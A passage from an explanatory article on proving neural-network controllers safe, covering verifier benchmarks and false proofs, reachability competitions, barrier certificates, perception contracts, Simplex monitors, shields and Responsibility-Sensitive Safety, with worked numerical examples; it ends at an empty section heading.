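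| Image classifiers with 17 or 19 convolutional layers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The size of the region explains much of this. In some of the VGG16 questions, only a single pixel varies, so most units stay on or stay off throughout the region. In the questions about transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, all 3,072 input numbers vary. The benchmark also excludes the easy transformer questions. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. Depth adds to the difficulty because the errors from relaxing one layer feed into the next, but these transformers had only two or three layers.

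Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. If a unit's input z is always positive, the unit just passes z on. Someone could replace it with

ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c

which also equals z. If z can be above or below c, the verifier now has two unstable units where it had none. A benchmark called Relusplitter uses this general idea to rewrite networks from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, without changing what they compute. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled 78% of its questions and nnenum, which had a perfect score on the original ACAS Xu networks, 11%.

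Developers can also make proofs easier by training a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this usually reduces its accuracy. The number of unstable units in the region is a better guide to whether a tool will succeed on a new network than the number of weights.

### Who verifies the verifiers?

Unlike proof assistants, most neural network verifiers have no small program that checks a verdict of "proved". Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but the Reluplex paper acknowledges that this did not guarantee soundness.

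Competitions can't easily expose false proofs either. If no tool finds a counterexample, the organisers have to assume that the property holds, as *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) points out. Researchers have therefore built test problems whose answers they know in advance.

SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. All 50 of its questions in 2025 had a counterexample, so any reported proof was wrong. α,β-CROWN, whose own team had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported proofs for 12 other questions, and CORA, a zonotope-based tool, reported 18 proofs. The strict rule penalised none of these 30 false proofs, so the official count of 62 errors was too low. Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT puzzles into networks,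 much as in the NP-completeness proof, with 50 solvable puzzles and 50 unsolvable ones. Three tools got all 100 right, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach and built networks for which the property is certain to hold. One of their constructions begins with

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

which equals t for every x between a and b. Whatever network comes next receives the same input throughout the region, so its output can't change, however large it is. Another construction uses pairs of units that compute ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), where b is greater than c. The difference is never negative, but a verifier that relaxes the two units separately may conclude that it could be. Tests of five leading verifiers uncovered several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error.

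A more thorough remedy would be for verifiers to output proofs that a small independent program could check. For the small network above, the proof could be the table of four cases with an inequality for each. A proof for a large network could have millions of cases, but a computer could still check them one by one. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. In the meantime, engineers can prove a stricter bound than they need. If an output must stay below 2.5, they can prove that it stays below 2.4. Rounding errors in the proof are then unlikely to hide an output above 2.5, though a bug still could.

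### What local robustness means for a safety engineer

Many of the competition's questions concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input, with radius δ, if changing each number in the input by at most δ never alters the label. This rules out adversarial examples within that distance.

The radius within which a network's advice stays the same varies from input to input. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At three of them, the advice stayed the same up to a radius of 0.1, the largest they tried, while at the other two it could change within 0.05. Proof time also rose steeply with the radius. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

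For image classifiers, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, using networks trained specifically to be verifiable. When each pixel value could change by 2/255, the better of two networks had an ordinary accuracy of 84% and a certified accuracy of 66%. At 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Networks trained only for accuracy can exceed 95% on the same photographs, so a developer who wants these proofs currently gives up a lot of ordinary accuracy.

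The next image a car's camera records will almost certainly differ from every verified image by more than 2/255 in many pixels, so such proofs are unlikely to apply to it. Verifying each image as it arrives would avoid this, but a camera may record 30 images a second, and a verifier can take minutes to check one. Certified accuracy is therefore most useful for comparing networks and for estimating how many similar images a network would classify the same way after small changes.

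Engineers care more about physical changes than about pixel values, and some benchmarks are designed to represent those changes. MetaRoom tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves. In 2025 the leading tools settled nearly all of its 100 questions, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses one network to generate a picture of a car at a given distance and a second to estimate the distance from the picture. Engineers can then state the property in terms of distance, without defining a car in pixels. However, the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, and a camera on a real road would record many others.

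Counterexamples also need interpretation. On a benchmark of German traffic signs in 2025, α,β-CROWN refuted robustness in 43 of 45 cases and proved it in none, although two of the three networks had an ordinary accuracy above 95%. This is a clear warning against relying on those networks. On a benchmark for detecting sentences such as "are you a robot?", the tool refuted 647 of 1,080 properties, but these results are harder to interpret. The verifier searches a box of numbers that represents many rewordings of a sentence, and the point it finds may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

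The ACAS Xu proofs are more useful to an engineer because they cover ranges of distances, angles and speeds that the next encounter may well fall within. But even these proofs deal with only one advisory at a time. To show that an aircraft following the advisories avoids a collision, engineers also have to model how it moves between them.

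## How is a vehicle with a learned controller proved safe?

Kaulen and colleagues distinguish open-loop verification, which checks a network by itself, from closed-loop verification, which checks it together with the system it controls. An open-loop proof might show that a car's network always brakes fully when an obstacle is less than 20 metres away. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, so it can still hit the obstacle. Conversely, a network that steers the wrong way for a tenth of a second breaks a rule about single decisions, but the car may still be safe because the next command corrects the error.

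### Following every possible path at once

Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle can get into from given starting states. With a learned controller, the analysis first bounds the commands the network could give in the current set of states, often by bound propagation. It then bounds the motions those commands could cause before the controller's next decision, and repeats both steps from the resulting set of states. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the period the calculation covers.

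*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly "friendly competition" for tools that prove the safety of vehicles with learned controllers. In its adaptive cruise control benchmark, one car follows another, and a network with five layers of 20 units chooses the follower's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The follower starts between 10 and 11 metres along the road, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The leader starts between 90 and 110 metres, at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and then receives a command to brake at 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds. At the follower's starting speed, the minimum gap is 52 to 52.28 metres.

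The first step is easy to work out by hand. The leader starts between 90 and 110 metres and the follower between 10 and 11, so the gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The leader is 1.8 to 2.2 metres per second faster, so in 0.1 seconds the gap grows by 0.18 to 0.22 metres, to between 79.18 and 100.22 metres. Both accelerations start at zero and build up gradually, so they change this result by a few millimetres at most. The tool then feeds the new ranges to the network, bounds its next command and repeats the process, taking 50 rounds to cover five seconds.

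This specification is less demanding than it looks. If the follower kept its speed, the gap would still be about 67 metres after five seconds in the worst case, and the car would not break the rule for more than six seconds. The proof therefore mainly shows that the network doesn't make the car speed up when it shouldn't.

### Why errors accumulate

Suppose a car is within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and its network moves it halfway back to the centre at each step. After one step the car is within 0.5 metres. A tool that stores only ranges adds the offset, between −1 and 1, to the correction, between −0.5 and 0.5, and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5. The ranges don't include the fact that a car on the left always gets a correction to the right. After ten steps the car is less than a millimetre from the centre, but the computed range extends 58 metres to each side.

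*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes two sources of excess in the computed reachable set. One-step error arises within a single round, partly because the link between state and command is lost. Multi-step error builds up over successive rounds in methods that divide the possible states into a grid. After every round, these methods enlarge the reachable set to fill whole cells, and the next round starts from the enlarged set.

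Most tools now keep a formula that links the current state to the starting state, plus a small error term. In the lane example, the formula would give the new offset as half the old one. Tools also split the starting states into smaller sets and analyse each separately. Cai and colleagues join several rounds into one large network, so that a network verifier can bound them all together.

### What the tools proved in 2026

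Four tools attempted the competition's 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. "Open" means a tool reached no verdict, and a dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result. Times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 0.12 | Proved, 0.49 |
| Cart with a rotating weight (3 controllers) | 3 proved, 2.4 to 9.0 | 3 proved, 2.9 to 7.1 | 2 proved, 0.04 each | 3 proved, 0.12 to 66 |
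| Unicycle | Proved, 8.0 | Proved, 10.5 | – | Proved, 7.1 |
| VerticalCAS (8 cases) | 3 proved, 5 refuted, under 0.3 each | 3 proved, 5 refuted, under 0.4 each | – | 2 proved, 2 refuted, under 0.03 each |
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4.1 | Proved, 0.65 | Refuted, 0.03 | Proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 1 open, 1 refuted, 5.6 each | 1 proved, 67; 1 refuted, 1.2 | – | 1 proved, 825; 1 refuted, 0.4 |
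| Airplane | Refuted, 6.8 | Refuted, 6.1 | – | Refuted, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | Proved, 5.2 | Proved, 3.2 | Unclear, 0.9 | Proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 | Proved, 3,466 | – | Smaller starting set only, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | Open, 95 | – | – | Smaller starting set only, 7.5 |
| Robot navigation (2 controllers) | 2 proved, 412 and 2.3 | 2 proved, 135 and 22 | 1 proved, 33 | 1 proved, 7.6 |
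| Pole on a cart | Smaller starting set only, 227 | Open, 6.5 | – | – |

The tools correctly refuted the airplane controller and one double-pendulum controller, since both break their specifications. The immrax results are harder to compare because it treats the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analyses a slightly different system. This explains why it refuted the single pendulum, which the other three tools proved meets its specification. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as refuted in a table but describe it as verified in the text.

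No tool proved the docking benchmark in full. Its speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other spacecraft, and CORA's reachable set grew out of control. The pole on a cart is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can grow over 500 steps. In the navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds for a conventionally trained network but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

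VerticalCAS is a version of ACAS X that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and gives new advice every second. In the benchmark, an intruder is 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical distance between them must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The specification covers every response the pilot is allowed to make, but the tools checked only two fixed policies, in which the pilot always chooses either the middle allowed acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

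CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases. With the middle acceleration, the aircraft was safe at the two slower descent rates, and with the worst it was safe only at the slowest. The failures at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second are not evidence of bad advice, because even an immediate pull-up from 129 feet at the model's strongest acceleration, a third of gravity, would leave less than 100 feet after two seconds.

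The benchmarks are still small, and no controller has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. The set of proved and refuted cases has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become much faster.

### Certificates with no time limit

A reachability proof usually covers a fixed period, such as the five seconds in the cruise control benchmark. The braking proof for a hand-written controller had no time limit because it used an invariant. A barrier certificate extends this idea to systems that are harder to solve by hand. It is a function B of the vehicle's state that meets three conditions:

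- B is zero or more in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero or more, its rate of change is at least −λB, for some fixed positive number λ.

The third condition lets B shrink towards zero but never cross it, so the vehicle can never reach an unsafe state.

For the vehicle that must stop before point m, the earlier invariant gives a suitable function:

B = 2b(m − x) − v²

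If the vehicle accelerates at a, with a negative when it brakes, B changes at the rate −2v(a + b). For a moving vehicle, the third condition then becomes

a ≤ λB/(2v) − b

With b = 5, λ = 0.5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, B is 600 at 100 metres from m, and the vehicle may accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 40 metres, B is zero and the vehicle must brake at 5 metres per second squared.

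With a learned controller, the network's output replaces *a*, and engineers have to prove the inequality for every position and speed at which *B* is zero or more. A network verifier is the tool for checking this, because the condition covers all inputs in a region. A controller that acts only every tenth of a second needs extra margin, because the formula assumes that it reacts continuously.

For braking in a straight line, researchers can use physics to guess a good B. For a drone with 12 state variables, guessing one may be very hard, so they can train a second network to serve as B. They sample states and adjust the network wherever it violates a condition. A verifier then searches for violations between the samples, and the researchers add any counterexamples to the next round of training. Once the verifier proves that no violations remain, B is a valid certificate, regardless of how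 it was trained.

The check is harder than verifying the controller alone, because it involves B, its slope, the controller and the vehicle's motion all at once. A more flexible network can fit more complicated systems but is harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues mention a related use of α,β-CROWN, on neural Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at a target state and keeps falling as the system moves, which proves that the system settles at the target. (Barrier functions can also correct unsafe commands during operation.)

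### Joining a network proof to a system proof

Another approach is to prove the system safe for any controller that follows a certain rule, then verify that the network follows it. The earlier braking proof requires only that the controller brake whenever the condition for accelerating fails. The proof therefore covers any network that does this, with no time limit. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes VerSAILLE, a method that derives such rules from KeYmaera X proofs. The paper applies a similar idea to drug dosing.

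Every 12 hours, the network sets a patient's dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The dose depends on the patient's current concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The aim is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

In the model, each dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which the drug gradually clears. The peak is proportional to the dose, so it equals the dose times a constant K. If f(c) is the dose the network chooses at concentration c, the rule is

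for every c from 0 to the limit, c + K·f(c) ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is 20 milligrams per litre and a 100-milligram dose adds at most 1 milligram per litre. With 12 milligrams per litre in the blood, the network may prescribe up to 800 milligrams. This rule is linear, so the network verifier Marabou can check whether the network obeys it.

The rest of the proof is an induction in the proof assistant Rocq. The theorem requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak, so when the network chooses a dose, earlier doses have already peaked and their contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most K·f(c), so the total stays within the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies. The specification language Vehicle translates one specification for both tools, so both halves of the proof use the same version of the rule.

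The result depends on several assumptions. The Rocq proof takes Marabou's answer as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the theorem. Marabou also could not easily handle the exact form of the inequality, so Sirman and colleagues treated very small doses near the limit as zero. The theorem counts only doses that the network has given, not any drug in the blood beforehand. Someone must supply each patient's absorption and clearance rates, which change if the kidneys start to fail.

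The model also treats the body as a single container and assumes that patients swallow the drug, but doctors give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The theorem covers only overdoses, so a network that prescribed almost nothing would satisfy it, and the researchers did not evaluate how well their network treats infections. The study is therefore best seen as a demonstration of the method, which should work for other systems with a simple enough rule.

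### Perception contracts

The proofs so far assume that the controller receives exact distances, speeds or concentrations. A camera supplies an image instead, which again raises the problem of defining real objects in terms of pixels. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois deals with this by separating what it can prove from what it can only measure.

A perception contract M gives, for each true state x, the set of estimates that the perception software may report. It must meet two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance means the software's estimate lies in M(x) in every state and environment covered. Correctness means the vehicle stays safe whatever estimates in M(x) the controller receives. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. The driver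 can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 miles per hour below the limit.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues applied the idea to lane keeping in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021). The network LaneNet estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. The researchers ran it on simulated images and fitted linear formulas to its typical estimates. Their contract allows as much error around these formulas as the car can tolerate without leaving the lane. CBMC, a program-checking tool, then proved that the controller is safe with any estimate the contract allows.

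Whether LaneNet stays within the contract has to be tested. Its estimates matched the contract in over 90% of cases under some conditions, but less often under others. The proof also assumes a straight road and a simple model of steering.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, studied an aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres from touchdown. They varied the brightness and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm learns a contract from sampled images and computes the aircraft's reachable set. If part of that set lies outside the safe approach corridor, the algorithm splits the starting positions, removes lighting conditions in which perception is poor, and repeats the process. After 12 rounds it had a contract that kept the aircraft in the corridor. The conditions it removed included strong glare that hid the runway markings from the software.

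The contract held for 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates. In 30 simulated landings under the approved lighting, it held for 98.6% of estimates and failed for an average of about 14 per landing. The theorem's premise therefore probably failed during many of these landings, even though all 30 were safe. Of ten landings under rejected lighting, eight left the corridor. The contract is useful for finding dangerous conditions, but the evidence for safety in the approved ones is partly statistical and applies only if real flights resemble the samples.

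*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* shows what can happen when conformance fails. Its simulated cars used a camera for cruise control and lane keeping in 54 scenarios, most of them in bad weather. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with the real perception networks. The researchers then used a contract in reverse. They computed the set of true states that could have produced each estimate, and the controller acted on the riskiest state in the set. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe. In the other 12, the set sometimes left out the true state, so the theorem's premise did not hold.

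Quanta Magazine reported in January 2024 that Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aeroplane later that year.

### A stand-in for the camera

Engineers can also replace the camera with a network that generates images, as in the competition benchmark on estimating a car's distance. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. The aircraft's network takes an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

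The researchers trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the aircraft's network produces a larger network with four inputs instead of 128, and a verifier can search all the values of those four inputs.

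The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position across its width if its heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards. When the starting heading was within 10 degrees of straight, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and then stopped changing. This makes the set an invariant, so the guarantee has no time limit.

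As in that benchmark, the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so the researchers measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. Most were close, but few if any matched exactly. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. The researchers also excluded the extreme values of the two extra inputs, which often produced unrealistic images. That exclusion is reasonable, but it further narrows what the proof covers.

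Cai and colleagues reduced the errors in this method by keeping the link between state and command and by joining several rounds together. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. On an emergency braking system whose images contain 24 times as many numbers, the older method could not prove any starting state safe, while theirs made a useful analysis possible.

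### Driving from camera to steering

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of systems that learn the whole task of driving. PilotNet, an early landmark of modern deep learning, learned from human drivers to turn camera images into steering. Newer systems usually plan a path, and some also take instructions in everyday language or predict how the scene will change.

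Developers judge learned controllers mainly by benchmarks. The simplest benchmarks compare a planned path with the one a human driver took, which gives little evidence of safety because the system never has to recover from its own mistakes. In a simulator or on a road, a small error can take the car into a situation that is rare in its training data, where it is likely to make a larger error. Guan and colleagues list safety assurance during operation among the field's open problems.

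No one appears to have proved a full-size system of this kind safe on real camera images. The closest results cover taxiing and emergency braking, with small generated images and simple surroundings. In principle, engineers could write a contract for the steering command itself, listing the angles that keep the car in its lane from each true position. They could prove that any command within the contract is safe, but they would still have to measure how often the network's commands fall within it.

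Many newer systems still produce intermediate results, such as a map of which space is occupied, and a contract could also be written for these. A proof could then cover the planning that uses the map, if the planner is simple enough to verify. Testing would still be needed to check the map's accuracy.

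## Can a simple monitor protect an unverified system?

Engineers can add a runtime monitor and a fallback controller to a driving network and verify only these smaller components. The monitor checks each command before the vehicle carries it out, and the fallback controller takes over when a command fails the check. If both are correct, the vehicle stays safe whatever commands the network issues. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* presents this approach as a practical option while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible.

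### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network; a high-assurance controller simple enough to verify; and a decision module that chooses between them. The module keeps the high-performance controller in use only while the high-assurance controller could still bring the vehicle to safety.

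Suppose a network proposes an acceleration every half second for the vehicle that must stop before a point m. At 20 metres per second, the earlier proof allows the vehicle to accelerate only if m is at least 54.35 metres away. The decision module calculates this distance for the current speed. If there is enough room, it passes on the network's command, capped at the maximum acceleration A, and otherwise it brakes. Because the module ensures the braking that the proof requires, nobody has to verify the network, and the theorem holds however often engineers retrain it.

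*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states the assumptions behind the general theorem. The check must be sound, meaning that it never passes an unsafe action. The vehicle must start in a set of states where the fallback always has a safe action that keeps the vehicle in that set. The monitor must also operate under the conditions its designers assumed. The proof is then short, because every action the vehicle carries out either passed a sound check or came from the fallback.

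Most of the work is calculating that set of states. If the set is too large, the monitor switches to the fallback too late, and if it is too small, the fallback takes over when there is no danger.

### Shields

A computer can also work out the monitor's rules from a specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a game between a system and its environment. In each round the environment makes a move and the system chooses an action. The system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state.

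One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

The algorithm first marks the states in which the tank has overflowed or run dry as lost. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region W. In a state s, the shield allows the actions

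{a : every state that a could lead to from s is in W}

The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to its limit. Near the bottom, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The whole game has 602 states.

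A shield can either give the learner a list of allowed actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. It works during training, so a system can learn by trial and error without ever flooding the room. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if the environment could then force a violation whatever the system did later.

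The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If a leak drained 2 litres a second, the tank could run dry despite the shield. The shield also has to stay on after training, because the learner may not have learned to avoid mistakes that the shield always corrected.

### Filters that make the smallest change

Full braking is a drastic response when a slight correction would do. A barrier-function filter makes the smallest change to a command that keeps a barrier condition true. For the vehicle approaching m, the function B = 2b(m − x) − v² gave the condition a ≤ λB/(2v) − b. If the network proposes an acceleration u, the filter chooses the a that minimises

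(a − u)² subject to a ≤ λB/(2v) − b

With only one command to adjust, the filter outputs the smaller of u and the limit. At 20 metres per second, with b = 5 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 2.5 metres per second squared when m is 100 metres away and −2.5 when it is 60 metres away. If the network proposes an acceleration of 1, the filter passes it unchanged at 100 metres and replaces it with moderate braking at 60. The Simplex monitor would still let the vehicle accelerate at 60 metres, and would brake at the full 5 once it came too close. The filter acts earlier and more gently, though a larger λ would make it act later.

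A drone has to adjust several commands at once, so its computer must solve an optimisation problem at every control step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) lists several difficulties with this approach. For some vehicles, engineers can't guarantee that the computer will finish in time. The problem may also have no solution, for instance if the condition requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver. This can't happen in the example, where the limit never falls below −b while B is zero or more, but finding a function with this property for a complicated vehicle is an open problem. Near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can also turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

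Some designers instead blend the two controllers' commands, giving the safe one more weight as danger grows. It is hard to prove that a blend is safe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command may steer straight into it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A monitor for a car needs a definition of safe driving among other road users. In 2017 the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built it from five rules:

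1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The mathematics for the first rule gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero:

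d = vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − V²/(2B)

Here v and V are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time and A is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B. Loos and colleagues had proved the same condition for two cars in 2011, using different notation. RSS extends the idea to sideways movement, junctions and responsibility for crashes.

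Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, A = 3, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. During the reaction time the rear car covers 30 + 1.5 = 31.5 metres and reaches 33 metres per second. It then needs 33²/10 = 108.9 metres to stop. The front car can stop in 900/16 = 56.25 metres, so the safe gap is 31.5 + 108.9 − 56.25 = 84.15 metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has ρ seconds to react, then must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is unsafe. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction over the episodes in which the gap is unsafe. The gap always becomes unsafe before a collision, and at that moment it is still just large enough for the required response. Each episode therefore ends without contact, and the same argument applies to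 the next.

RSS defines a safe sideways gap in a similar way. Two cars can collide only if both gaps are too small, and the required response depends on which gap became unsafe last. Cars travelling side by side on a motorway already lack a safe lengthwise gap, so if the sideways gap also becomes unsafe, they must stop moving towards each other. If a car gets too close to the one ahead in the same lane, the car behind must brake.

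When several other cars are nearby, a car calculates its limits for each one separately and obeys the strictest. This works because the definitions never create contradictory duties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, this could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead. They prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds as required, no two cars collide. Further definitions cover priority at junctions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a machine-checked proof in KeYmaera X, but only for movement along the road.

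If another driver breaks the rules, the fifth rule requires the car to make an evasive manoeuvre, provided it doesn't violate the car's duties to anyone else. This may be impossible, for example when there are cars on every side and one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore guarantees only that a car will not cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. Its designers took the idea from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others.

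### Who chooses the parameters?

If the rear car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, its stopping distance after the reaction time grows from 108.9 to 136.1 metres, and the safe gap grows from 84.15 to 111.4 metres. Other assumptions also make a large difference:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap at 30 metres per second |
|---|---|
| None | 84.15 m |
| Own braking is 4 instead of 5 | 111.4 m |
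| The front car can brake at 10 instead of 8 | 95.4 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 140.4 m |
| Reaction time is 0.5 seconds instead of 1 | 58.35 m |

A company that assumed braking of 5 m/s² for a car whose worn brakes delivered 4 m/s² could follow the formula exactly and still leave the car 27 metres short of the room it needs. Too much caution also causes problems. A gap of 111.4 metres is almost four seconds of driving, and on a busy motorway other drivers will probably move into it, forcing the car to drop back each time.

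Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, because they determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. The argument is convincing for the front car's braking. Measurement cannot settle that value, since some cars can brake harder than any practical limit. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also observes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. A car's own braking is different because engineers can measure it. A regulator could require the manufacturer to test it with worn tyres and on wet roads, and to use the worst result. Otherwise the manufacturer has a commercial reason to choose an optimistic figure, which would let its cars keep up better with traffic.

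### What monitors cost in practice

Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex monitor on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They used two fallback controllers, a slow one that could recover from more situations and a faster one. Calculating the states from which each could recover took about 100 minutes on a laptop. They imitated a fault by reversing the main controller's steering.

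In a simulation that matched the researchers' mathematical model, the monitor only had to look 0.05 seconds ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same check let it stray by as much as 11.4 metres, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking half a second ahead still led to three violations, the worst of them 1.11 metres. Only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept the robot within the limit in every test. Although the theorem still held for the model, the real robot's safety depended on a margin the researchers had found by experiment.

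They then used a neural network that had learned to imitate a human operator, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs on an outdoor track, the monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, apart from false alarms at the start and end. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The check was fast, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, out of the 50 available in each control period. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the monitor would intervene in daily use.

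The monitor reduced performance much more in the driving simulations of Bansal and colleagues. Their monitor stops the car if a lidar detector, written without machine learning, finds an obstacle that the driving network has missed. The researchers made the network miss a stationary obstacle by replaying commands it had given on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the monitor and in none with it. When the obstacle was harmlessly in the next lane, the unmonitored car finished every run, while the monitored car finished only one in ten because it kept stopping unnecessarily.

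Letting the monitor use the network's lane detection raised this to seven in ten, since the car could just release the throttle for obstacles outside its lane. In another simulator, the monitor reported the obstacle to the planner so it could choose a new path. The car then completed 29 of the 39 runs that had an obstacle in its lane.

Using lane detection makes the monitor depend on a learned component. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor still protects against missed obstacles as long as lane detection works, and argue that a car needs working lane detection anyway. But if lane and obstacle detection fail together, the risk can be higher than with the original monitor. In their car, the same network produced both outputs, so one confusing image might well disrupt both.

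Aircraft offer some of the clearest uses for monitors. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the AI pilot does. An industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses this kind of design.

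In cars, the closest common equivalent is automatic emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a US rule will make it standard on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The American Automobile Association tested existing systems and found that they helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at intersections. These systems generally have no safety proof, and some use learned perception themselves.

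### The monitor's perception may be learned too

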